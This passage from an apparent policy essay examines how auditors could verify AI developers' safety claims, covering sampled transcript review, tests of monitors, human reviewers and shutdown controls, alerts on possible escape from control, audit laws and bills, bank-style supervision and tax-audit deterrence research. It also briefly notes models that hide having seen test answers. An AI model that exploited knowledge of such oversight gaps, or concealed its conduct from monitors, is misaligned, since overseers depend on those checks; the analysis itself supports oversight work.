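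Published results often lack the details for such a calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' claims of zero or almost zero failures. One OpenAI result counted repeated attempts at a single task, which an auditor can't count as independent items. If a developer claims 0% without giving the number of attempts, an auditor can't calculate even a rough upper limit on the failure rate.

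### Cheaper ways to look for rare failures

AI models can read far more transcripts than people can, but the auditor has to know how often they miss a fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find four kinds of flaw in transcripts of AI tests. A single model found between 17% and 93% of the transcripts that human graders had judged flawed, depending on the model and the flaw. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would still have to measure how often they miss each kind of fault.

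If the model reading the records misses half the faults, the auditor needs to double the sample from 300,000 items to 600,000, which may be feasible with software. False alarms are a larger problem. The model that found 93% of flawed transcripts also flagged 14% of sound ones. In a sample of about 320,000, people would have to clear some 45,000 false alarms before the auditor could call the sample clean.

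Measuring the miss rate is hard when faults are rare. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed examples of each flaw but had no more than 62 of any one. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 transcripts, an auditor would have to search about 10 million transcripts to collect 100 natural examples.

The auditor can plant examples instead. According to a formula in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a reader that catches all n planted cases has a true catch rate of at least 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. For a reader that catches all 59 of 59 planted cases, that rate is at least 95%, but only for faults like the planted ones. For example, Mohl and colleagues found that their readers almost always flagged models that followed instructions to reveal they had seen the answers, but models that had the answers without such instructions rarely made it obvious.

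Sampling risky categories more heavily can save much more work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends this for rare but critical subjects, such as conversations about mental health crises. Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts, and a filter marks 100,000 of them as risky. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100 failures in total. If the filter catches at least 90% of failures, at least 90 would be among the risky transcripts. Finding no failures in a random sample of about 3,300 risky transcripts would then be enough to rule out that failure rate.

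The saving depends almost entirely on the share of failures the filter catches. If it catches only 10%, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean transcripts from the risky group. If that share is unknown, the auditor could read all 100,000 risky transcripts and still need almost 300,000 from the rest. The auditor should therefore test the filter's catch rate instead of relying on the developer's figure.

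An auditor can also sample the controls that should prevent a catastrophe, since these operate far more often than catastrophes happen. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a monitor misses a dangerous action, a human reviewer overlooks it and an emergency shutdown fails. If each control fails less than 5% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together less than once in 8,000 cases. The auditor could support this with 80 tests of each control, 240 in all, without a failure. Testing for the combined failure directly would take about 24,000 cases without one.

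The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one cause, such as an attacker who disables the logs, could defeat all three controls. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* avoids this assumption by measuring each later control only on the cases that got past the one before. That takes more planted cases but gives a sounder result. Sampling controls also can't show that the company chose adequate ones. Even so, testing controls seems the most practical use of record sampling at an AI developer, because the required samples are small and a trained person can usually tell whether a control worked.

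### A worked plan: alerts reviewed within 24 hours

Suppose a developer reports that, from July to September, its staff reviewed every serious alert from its monitoring software within 24 hours. The auditor and the developer agreed on written criteria for "serious" before July. The 24 hours start when the software raises the alert, not when someone opens a ticket, and the review is complete once a named reviewer has read the transcript and recorded a decision.

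The developer also agrees to keep the relevant records until the audit ends. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which routine deletion removed incident data before anyone could investigate. In the audit described here, the auditor counts an alert as late if its record is missing.

The sampling frame is the monitoring software's full list of alerts rather than the list of tickets, because an alert that everyone ignored may never have become a ticket. To test whether the list of alerts is complete, the auditor compares it with the records of an outside service that sends the alerts to staff. During the three months, the auditor also triggers 59 harmless test events at random times without warning the reviewers. If all 59 appear on the list, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of similar events reach it. This test can't cover kinds of events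 that the monitor was never designed to detect.

After removing the test events, the auditor has 12,000 alerts and divides them into three groups. The most dangerous alerts are too important to risk missing in a random sample, so the auditor checks all of them. The minor alerts also need checking, because staff could appear to meet the deadline by marking a serious alert as minor.

| Group | Alerts | Auditor examines | Meaning of a clean result |
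|---|---|---|---|
| Possible weapons help or escape from control | 50 | All 50 | Staff reviewed all of them in time |
| Other alerts marked serious | 1,950 | 149 at random | Fewer than 2%, or 39, were late (95% confidence) |
| Alerts marked minor | 10,000 | 299 at random | Fewer than 1%, or 100, were really serious (95% confidence) |

The developer gives the auditor the list of alerts and a hash of all review records before the auditor draws the sample, so staff can't backdate reviews of the chosen alerts. For each alert, the auditor compares the recorded review time with login and file-access records from a separate system. The auditor also reads the transcript, since a reviewer who closed the alert after two seconds may not have reviewed it. A second auditor repeats some of the checks without seeing the first auditor's results.

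If the checks find no problems, the auditor can report the three results in the table but can't confirm that staff reviewed "every" serious alert in time. The second group could still contain up to 38 late reviews, and the third could contain up to 99 serious alerts that staff had marked as minor.

One late review among the 149 would show that the developer's claim is false as written. The auditor could then say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3.1% of the alerts in that group, or roughly 61, were reviewed late. One serious alert among the 299 marked minor would suggest about 33 in the whole group, though with a wide margin of error. If the auditor finds a backdated review, they would next examine every alert that the same person handled.

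## The case for checking every developer: scheduled audits and continuous supervision

An authority that oversees only a handful of frontier developers can audit all of them instead of choosing some at random. Each firm's audit probability is then 1, so the deterrence condition becomes d × F ≥ G. For a given gain from misreporting, deterrence depends only on how good the audit is and how much the company loses if caught.

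Some people who want to check every developer favour scheduled audits, like those of listed companies' accounts, while others favour continuous supervision, like that of banks.

### Scheduled audits and four levels of assurance

The policy researcher Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors set out a detailed plan for scheduled audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Private auditors, either companies or nonprofits, would verify developers' claims about safety and security. They would also compare each developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

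The auditors would examine the whole company, not just individual models. A model can do harm before its release, for instance if someone steals it or the company uses it carelessly in its own research, and testing the released product would reveal neither problem. Auditors would therefore need to interview staff and see training processes, governance records and figures on how the company allocates its computing power.

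Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the plan grades them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe one system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on that information and examines more of the company. The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1, which matches the best of current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors get more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at company-level risks. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organizationally out of reach for now. A leading developer could therefore pass the best audit they think achievable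 in the near term and still have deceived its auditor about something important, which is a serious limitation if the audit is meant to keep self-reports truthful.

A yearly audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Under the plan, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when they no longer held. Auditors would check slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration. This brings the plan close to supervision, except that private auditors can only report what they find, while supervisors can order a company to act.

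### Audit laws in Illinois and California

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. This summary comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws.

California's new laws concern the supply of auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organizations. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. In Virginia, HB 797 directed a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027.

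Even when every developer is audited yearly, the auditors have to choose which records to open. The standards that California's working groups develop could require this choice to be random, so that developers can't steer auditors towards their best files.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would create three kinds of check. The size limits in the table are totals over the previous three years and apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

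| Check | Developers covered | Question for the auditor | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Has the company substantially followed its own safety framework? | Every year |
| Assessment by a licensed organization | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? | At least every six months |
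| Ad hoc assessment | Same as for the six-monthly assessment | Were earlier findings right, has the company fixed its problems, or has the risk changed? | Whenever the government orders one |

A company with an undemanding framework could easily pass the compliance audit, since the auditor only checks whether the company has kept its own promises. The six-monthly assessment covers the promises themselves. The assessor judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, taking into account the probability and size of both. Competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a company meets that standard.

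The licensed organization would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its remedies, and the organization would have another seven to give an opinion on whether they were adequate. If the organization later concluded that new information undermined a favourable finding, it would have to report this within seven days.

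The bill would also give these organizations a strong reason to report problems. The government would have to revoke an organization's licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended adequate remedies that the developer failed to carry out. This might lead cautious organizations to recommend far more remedies than a developer needs. However, the bill would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct.

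The audit and assessment provisions don't mention random selection, but they leave room for it in two places. The Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements for assessments and could require random sampling of records. The official in charge could also order an ad hoc assessment "at any time" to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and could choose the date and the finding by lottery. A developer might object that the bill allows such orders only when the official judges them necessary.

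The bill has five original cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, who has spoken of its focus on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI has also endorsed the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

Its prospects in this Congress are poor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

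A federal law could also displace Illinois's audits. The FRONTIER Act comes from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A June draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### The White House accord

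Six companies have agreed to hire auditors without a law requiring it. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with the White House in September, and on December 3 they agreed on the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance.

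Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Stan points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. The dated commitments also don't specify who may serve as an auditor, which records the auditor may see, or how the auditor will choose among those records. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow job that might not even reach AAL-1. The accord could still be useful if it gets all six companies used to having an outsider read their records before any federal law requires it.

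### Supervision on the banking model

Unlike an auditor, who leaves after writing the report, a bank supervisor stays. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as the power of officials to gather private information from a company and to use their own judgement in deciding how to act on it. Without opening a formal investigation, bank supervisors can read internal documents, question employees at every level, evaluate new products before a bank launches them and require changes.

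To apply this to AI, legislators would bar companies from training models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on each company's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then request more information about anything that worried them and observe internal meetings. At first they might mainly pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

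Wills thinks this approach suits a field that changes quickly and whose worst risks are still speculative. Officials can build expertise and an early warning system before legislators commit to rules that may soon be obsolete. They would also learn about new capabilities that a developer has kept inside the company, which an audit tied to a product launch could miss.

Under continuous supervision, the largest American banks send the Federal Reserve daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisory staff spend most of their time reading them. The staff also meet regularly with each bank's managers and occasionally examine one subject in depth. They look first at how the bank manages its risks, and check the underlying data when a question is especially important or they doubt what the bank has told them. Officials supervising an AI developer might similarly read summaries from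 the company's monitoring software every week and repeat a safety test only when its result surprised them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and gives its resident inspectors offices at power plants. Officials have to see a reactor to inspect it, but they can read a bank's files from anywhere, and British regulators tend not to station staff permanently in banks. AI developers probably resemble banks in this respect. The main exception is work on a model's internals, which officials should do on the company's premises because a government copy of the model would give thieves another target.

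### Twenty officials per company

Full-time supervision of individual firms is too expensive for most industries. It makes sense only where a failure could greatly harm the public and there are few firms to supervise. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), or 120 to 160 people in total.

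Advocates of continuous supervision for AI count between three and six American companies at the frontier. At 15 to 20 officials per company, supervising six companies would take 90 to 120 officials, while supervising 1,000 would take 15,000 to 20,000. The small number of developers makes continuous supervision affordable, though it also makes it hard to learn much by sampling firms.

The cost would also be small next to what the companies spend. If an official costs $400,000 a year including overheads, a team of 20 costs $8 million. A company at the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a fee to pay for the team would add about 0.24% to that. Financial regulators commonly fund themselves through such fees.

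Advocates give three other reasons for continuous supervision:

- Companies can learn to satisfy a fixed list of reporting requirements while ignoring its purpose. This is harder when officials can request any document at any time.
- Large AI developers are difficult to understand from outside. A team that follows one company for years learns how its systems work and who makes the decisions.
- Danger can arise between audits. Some of the most serious risks may come from models that a company uses in its own research before releasing them.

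These reasons are plausible, but they rest on an analogy. Banks and nuclear plants may have this kind of oversight partly because their failures frighten the public, and supervision of American banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Bank and nuclear supervisors can also use established measures of risk, which AI still lacks. Advocates reply that if nobody knows how to measure a model's safety, supervisors who can adjust their methods should do better than fixed audit rules. Without established measures, however, a company could also dispute almost any judgement those supervisors made.

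### Who does the auditing in nine other industries

Governments have to decide how much of the checking to do themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine existing audit regimes, including those for aircraft, radio devices, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They scored each industry on how severe and uncertain its risks were, how hard companies' claims were to verify, how sensitive the information was and how far a few firms dominated the market.

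Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high, as with aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity. Private firms did most of it for company accounts, where the potential harm is smaller, and for radio devices, which are too numerous and varied for a government agency to check individually.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend splitting audits between public bodies and private auditors. Public officials, or experts they appoint, should run the model tests that concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security and standard tests that require only the model's answers. This split could change over time. In several of the industries, public bodies first learned from their own access to companies, then wrote standard guidelines and left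 more of the auditing to private firms.

The public share of this work would require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. Stein and colleagues assume that some audits would need up to a dozen people to investigate a single threat. Investigating four threats at each of six companies at the same time, with a dozen people per threat, would take 288 people. The 90 to 120 officials in a bank-style system could therefore follow the companies closely but would probably need help with the testing.

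The estimate is rough. Stein and colleagues scaled staff numbers from other industries to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and they acknowledge that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. In their comparison, they also describe who audits whom but do not measure which arrangements work best.

### Capture, client fees and scarce experts

Critics of continuous supervision worry most about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Supervisors have wide discretion, do much of their work in confidence and may deal with the same managers for years. Some hope for a well-paid job at the company, and others come to share its staff's views. Wills considers the risk especially high where companies can pay much more than the government, as AI developers can. The industry has only six companies, so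 an official who antagonizes one loses a sixth of the potential employers in it.

Financial and nuclear regulators have developed several defences against officials becoming too lenient with the companies they supervise. They can move officials to a different company at least every five years, ban them for several years after they leave from working for a company they supervised, and have another agency review their decisions. They can also examine one subject at all the companies at once, which makes it easier to notice if one team has been too lenient.

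Having so few AI developers makes some of these defences easier and others harder. One team could compare incident handling at all six companies within a few months. But a ban on working for developers would exclude departing officials from much of their field, so fewer experts might take the job. Wills concludes that capture and the other drawbacks call for careful design but don't outweigh the benefits of supervision.

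A company that chooses and pays its own private auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Stein and colleagues cite research showing that private auditors do worse work when they have conflicts of interest with the companies they audit. An audit firm with three of the six developers as clients would lose a third of its income from developers if one left.

The House of Representatives bill would bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and would ban fees that depend on the result. But the developer would still choose its compliance auditor and could choose another the next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further by recommending compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. It also proposes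 a nonprofit body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Both systems need experts whom the developers also want to hire. Licences and registries can keep out incompetent auditors, but they don't increase the supply of competent ones. The FRONTIER Act seems to anticipate a shortage. It would give the largest developers at least a year to hire a licensed organization, starting from the day the government first licensed one with room for a client. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether these organizations had enough capacity to meet demand. Wills hopes that some experts will accept lower pay for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. If a country adopted both scheduled audits and continuous supervision, the two would compete for the same people.

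Even a large team of supervisors depends on the company for most of what it learns. Twenty officials can't read everything that thousands of employees write, and employees who want to hide something can discuss it in person. The officials rely on summaries that the company prepares, so they need a way to choose which ones to check against the original records, and random sampling provides one.

### Unannounced checks

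A developer can prepare for a scheduled audit because it knows when the audit will happen. This matters less where the developer keeps good records, because the auditor can later sample records from the whole year. But some lapses leave little trace in the records, such as nobody watching the alerts on a Sunday night or engineers sharing passwords.

Suppose a developer leaves its night-time monitoring unstaffed for ten weeks of the year. If the auditor visits in one announced week, the company can make sure that it has staff on duty. If the auditor instead visits in four weeks drawn at random and kept secret, the chance that at least one visit falls within the lapse is

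1 − (42 × 41 × 40 × 39) / (52 × 51 × 50 × 49) = 59%.

The chance rises to 94% for a lapse of half a year and falls to 8% for a lapse of a single week. (These figures assume that the auditor recognizes the lapse on seeing it.)

If the company knows that there will be exactly four visits, it can relax after the fourth. The auditor can prevent this by holding a separate draw every week with a one-in-13 chance of a visit, which still averages four visits a year. The chance of catching the ten-week lapse drops slightly, to 55%, but the company could be visited in any week. Every developer faces these draws, so only the dates are random and no firm goes unchecked for long.

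Random checks can also limit the damage from capture. Supervisors who have grown too close to a company do harm mainly by choosing not to look, and random selection takes away some of that choice. For example, a separate office might randomly select 20 of the 200 concerns a team closed that year and have officials from outside the team reopen them. If the team had wrongly closed 20 of the 200, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of those cases. The outside officials would still have to recognize the mistake without the team's knowledge of the company.

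A regulator could also use a lottery to weaken the link between auditors and their clients. It could collect a fee from every developer and assign accredited auditors at random, so that no auditor would gain future work by being lenient. With few qualified firms, there might not be many left to draw from after the regulator excluded those with a conflict of interest.

Unannounced checks would also let a small number of experts cover more companies. A dozen specialists can't be at six companies at once, but all six have to be ready if none of them knows where the specialists will go next. Bank supervisors already make unscheduled inquiries and spot checks. However, they choose the time and subject themselves, and a company that has dealt with the same team for years may learn to predict those choices.

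All of this requires a right of immediate access, which the dated commitments in the White House accord don't include. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors "timely" access but let developers impose security procedures on them. If those procedures took two days, a developer would have two days to put staff back on the night shift. An unannounced check of night-time monitoring would work only if the auditors already had security clearance and could enter the building or log in to the system the same night.

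## Does a higher chance of audit change what people report?

For taxes, the deterrence condition predicts much more cheating than actually occurs. The IRS audited about 0.3% of individual returns for 2020. Even if every audit found the hidden income and the IRS always added the 75% penalty for civil fraud under US law, evading a dollar of tax would cost only about half a cent on average (0.003 × $1.75). People who cared only about money would therefore evade as much tax as they could. Yet the IRS estimates that Americans pay about 85% of their tax voluntarily and on time.

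If people comply because they fear even a small chance of an audit, a few audits can prevent a lot of cheating. But more audits may change little if people comply because they are honest anyway or have no opportunity to cheat. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by raising the chance of an audit for some people, usually chosen by lottery, and comparing their reports with everyone else's.

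### Income that somebody else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The auditors found a lot of evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported to the government. Because third parties report most income in Denmark, evasion was modest overall. Past audits and letters threatening an audit both raised the amount of self-reported income that people declared, but neither changed the amount of third-party-reported income.

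This explains much of the puzzle. An American employee who leaves wages off a return has far more than a 0.3% chance of being caught, because IRS computers compare the return with the employer's report. The low audit rate matters mainly for income that nobody else reports. The research audits found that Americans misreport about 55% of that income, but the simple model predicts that they would hide nearly all of it at such low audit rates.

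Some of the Danish letters said the recipient would definitely be audited, and others said there was a 50% chance. The first kind had the larger effect, as the deterrence condition implies.

Outsiders can check some of what an AI developer reports about itself. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, that company can report the attack, and a cloud provider's bills show roughly how much computing the developer used. But outsiders rarely see the results of an internal test or a warning from the developer's own staff. Like a sole proprietor's income, these parts of the report leave the most room for misreporting, and the threat of an audit could change them the most.

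### Letters that threaten an audit

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue sent letters to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers, telling them it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared how their reported income and state tax changed from the previous year with the change among about 3,400 similar taxpayers who received no letter. The table shows the difference between the two groups. "Business owners" are people who had business or farm income and also paid estimated tax during the year.

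| Taxpayers | Effect on reported income | Effect on state tax |
|---|---|---|
| Business owners earning up to $100,000 | +$2,004 | +$186 |
| Others earning up to $100,000 | +$670 | +$36 |
| Both groups together | +$1,131 | +$87 |
| Everyone earning over $100,000 | −$1,945 (very uncertain) | −$288 (very uncertain) |

The $87 is about 6% of the tax these people paid. But the department had oversampled business owners, and when Coleman adjusted the sample to match the state's population, the gain fell to $41. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. A less variable measure, the balance people still owed when they filed, showed a clearer gain of $51.

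As in Denmark, most of the response came from people with more opportunity to evade. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) analysed the same experiment and found no statistically significant effect among people who had no self-employment or farm income and paid no estimated tax.

Blumenthal and her co-authors found that high earners, by contrast, reported sharply less tax after the letter. Coleman's averages can't confirm this, because incomes in the group varied so much that the $288 fall had a margin of error of nearly $5,000 either way. A second test, which ranks the changes to limit the effect of extreme incomes, did show a fall. Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, suggests that the letter may have signalled the start of a long negotiation in which the return was only the opening bid. A taxpayer who expects an auditor to reject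 some claims has a reason to start with more of them.

The evidence for this is thin. The comparison covered only 582 high earners, and some of them responded in the opposite way. Of those who got the letter, 21% declared an addition to their income, compared with 13% of those who didn't. But high earners were the people in the experiment most likely to have professional advice, so they are the closest match to a company with a legal department.

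The warning also gave people time to act before they filed. In one group of business owners with large deductions, those who received the letter paid $338 more in estimated tax than those who did not, which may have spared some of them a penalty. Such a warning helps a tax agency collect money, but it removes the evidence an authority would need to learn what the people it warned would have reported otherwise.

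The Minnesota letter said that an examination was certain, so it couldn't show whether people respond to the size of the risk. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) tested this in Uruguay with 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that owed value added tax. They paid an average of about $11,800 a year in tax, and the government could check their paper invoices only by auditing the firms.

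The tax authority sent every firm a letter. Some firms received only general information. Others also received one of three messages:

- The chance of an audit and the size of the penalty, which raised tax payments by 6.3% compared with the general letter.
- A warning that evading tax makes an audit more likely, which raised them by 7.4%.
- A list of public services that the missing tax could pay for. This raised payments by 4.3%, but the result was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

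Firms in Uruguay evade an estimated 26% of the value added tax they owe, so they pay $74 of every $100 due. The 6.3% rise in payments from the letter adds about $4.70, or 18% of the missing tax. Bérgolo and colleagues put the reduction in evasion at 24%, apparently by dividing 6.3 by 26.

The researchers had also varied the numbers in the first message without deceiving anyone, by calculating each audit rate and penalty from a random sample of 50 similar firms. One firm might read that its chance of an audit was 8% and another that it was 15%. Firms that read a higher number did not pay more, though they should have if they weighed risks as the deterrence condition assumes. Higher penalties made no difference either. In a separate group already selected for possible audits, the authority told some firms that their chance was 25% and others 50%, and both sets of firms responded about equally.

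A survey some months later found that the letter had lowered the firms' estimates of their audit risk, because most had imagined the risk to be higher than it was. They still paid more tax. Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that the letters worked through fear, and that frightened people give little weight to probabilities. This would also help to explain why Americans hide less of their unreported income than one would expect from the arithmetic.

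This is encouraging for an authority with a small budget, which could frighten people with only a few audits, but less so for anyone who wants to set p by formula. Doubling the audit rate from 25% to 50% doubles the expected loss from lying, yet in Uruguay it had almost no effect on what firms reported. The Danish result points the other way, perhaps because a certain audit differs in kind from a likely one, or because Danish individuals and Uruguayan firms interpreted their letters differently.

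Fear of an audit probably has less effect on a company that employs people to calculate its risks. The owner of a small shop may not know how rarely the tax office visits, but a frontier developer's lawyers would know how many audits the authority had carried out, what it had found and what the penalties had been.

### After the auditor has left

An audit can also change what people report in later years. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, followed taxpayers in a British programme of random audits that covered more than 53,000 returns. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for five years afterwards. This later change brought in between 60% and 65% of total revenue from the audits, or roughly another £1.50 to £1.90 for each pound the auditors recovered directly.

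Only people whose returns contained errors responded. The effect also lasted longer for steady sources of income, such as a pension, than for irregular ones. Fear of another audit doesn't predict that pattern, but what the auditor learned does. Once an auditor has established how large someone's pension is, a much smaller figure the next year will look wrong, whereas a bad year for a freelance business is always plausible.

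American results are similar in kind. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, a study of Italy that also reviews this literature, cites work by Jason DeBacker and colleagues (2018) on IRS audits of individuals, which found that people reported 0.4% more wage income and 7.5% more self-employment income over the three years after an audit. An earlier version of the British study found that reported tax rose by as much as 26% four years after the audit.

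These gains depend on auditors finding something. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm ran a laboratory experiment that varied the share of undeclared income an audit uncovered. People became more compliant after effective audits and less compliant after ineffective ones. Someone whose cheating is missed by a weak audit learns that d in the deterrence condition is low. Laboratory subjects play for small sums, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to a company that records what each auditor asked for.

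The British findings are a reason to audit AI developers on facts that stay true for a while, such as who can access the model weights or how staff classify incidents. A test score for one model is more like the freelancer's income, because the next model's score could differ for many reasons other than misreporting.

### People the IRS did not audit

A random audit scheme is supposed to work mainly by changing how people who aren't audited report. Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) estimated this effect for the United States in *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*. They used IRS research audits of returns for 2006 to 2015 to compare each person's misreporting with the ordinary audit rate for similar taxpayers three years earlier. They chose the delay because audits start late and news of them spreads slowly.

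Where the audit rate had been one percentage point higher, people who had partnership income, capital gains or alimony understated it by about $450 less per return. People with business, farm or rental income understated it by about $390 less, and wage earners by only $36 less. One point is a big change here, since the overall rate never rose much above 1%. People also overstated both their deductions and their tax credits by about $95 more. Plumley and colleagues suspect that some taxpayers moved their cheating from one line of the return to another, although this pattern disappeared in the second half of the period.

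After converting these amounts into tax, they estimate that each dollar the IRS spent on audits brought in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from people who became more careful. They also estimate that the fall in audit rates from 2009 to 2012 saved $211 million but lost at least $1.8 billion in revenue.

The top of that range deserves caution because audit rates were not assigned at random. The estimates rely mostly on changes in audit rates over the years, and the researchers could not separate the effects of these changes from those of other national events at the same time. The $20 figure comes from 2011 to 2015, when the IRS was also cutting other kinds of enforcement, so some of the effect attributed to audits may have come from those programmes. With a two-year delay instead of a three-year one, the indirect return falls to about $3.

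The response was also weaker among people with the highest incomes. A dollar of auditing indirectly brought in between $10 and $46 among people with incomes of $200,000 to $400,000, but between $7 and $23 among those with higher incomes. Plumley and colleagues suggest that the rich may be less responsive because they can hire sophisticated advisers, or that auditors may miss more of what they hide.

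An AI regulator could expect the threat of audit to deter less misreporting than it does for a tax agency. The IRS can deter millions of people with a few hundred thousand audits, whereas a regulator overseeing only six developers might already be auditing them all. Publishing a finding about one company could still lead the other five to correct their reports.

### Roads, town halls and a banned fish

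Tax researchers usually see only what people reported and what an auditor later found, both of which may differ from the truth. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken measured the truth separately in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. The government would ordinarily audit about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for officials in randomly chosen villages to learn, before construction began, that an audit was certain.

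After the villages finished their roads, engineers dug samples from the surface and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Missing spending, the gap between this estimate and the village's accounts, fell by about eight percentage points, from a little over a quarter of the cost to about a fifth.

This is strong evidence that a higher chance of audit changes behaviour as well as reports. But even when an audit was certain (p = 1), officials still couldn't account for about a fifth of the money. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which seldom led to punishment, so d and F stayed low. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the construction jobs to their own relatives, which is harder to punish than a false invoice.

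Brazil's federal audit agency regularly chooses municipalities by lottery and sends auditors to inspect their spending. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig, reports an experiment in which the agency temporarily raised the yearly audit risk for a random group of municipalities by about 20 percentage points. Irregularities in local purchasing became less common, but the researchers found no improvement in the quality of local health care or in how well municipalities followed the rules of a national cash benefit for poor families. Poor service at a clinic leaves auditors much less to examine than a purchase does, since purchases leave contracts and invoices.

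The Brazilian result is probably the best support for random audits, because the chance of an audit stayed well below 1. Those that responded were organizations with staff and budgets, although a small town's government has little in common with a technology company.

In *Slippery Fish*, Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak tested how inspectors in Chile should time their visits to enforce a seasonal ban on selling hake, a popular fish whose stocks had collapsed. They randomly varied how often inspectors visited markets and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. Mystery shoppers then tried to buy hake so the researchers could see what vendors did when no inspector was present.

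Predictable visits worked less well than unpredictable ones. More frequent visits also worked less well, which the deterrence condition doesn't predict. Each visit gave vendors another chance to study the inspectors. They learned to hide the fish, or to keep it frozen and claim they had bought it before the ban, so in the model's terms raising p lowered d.

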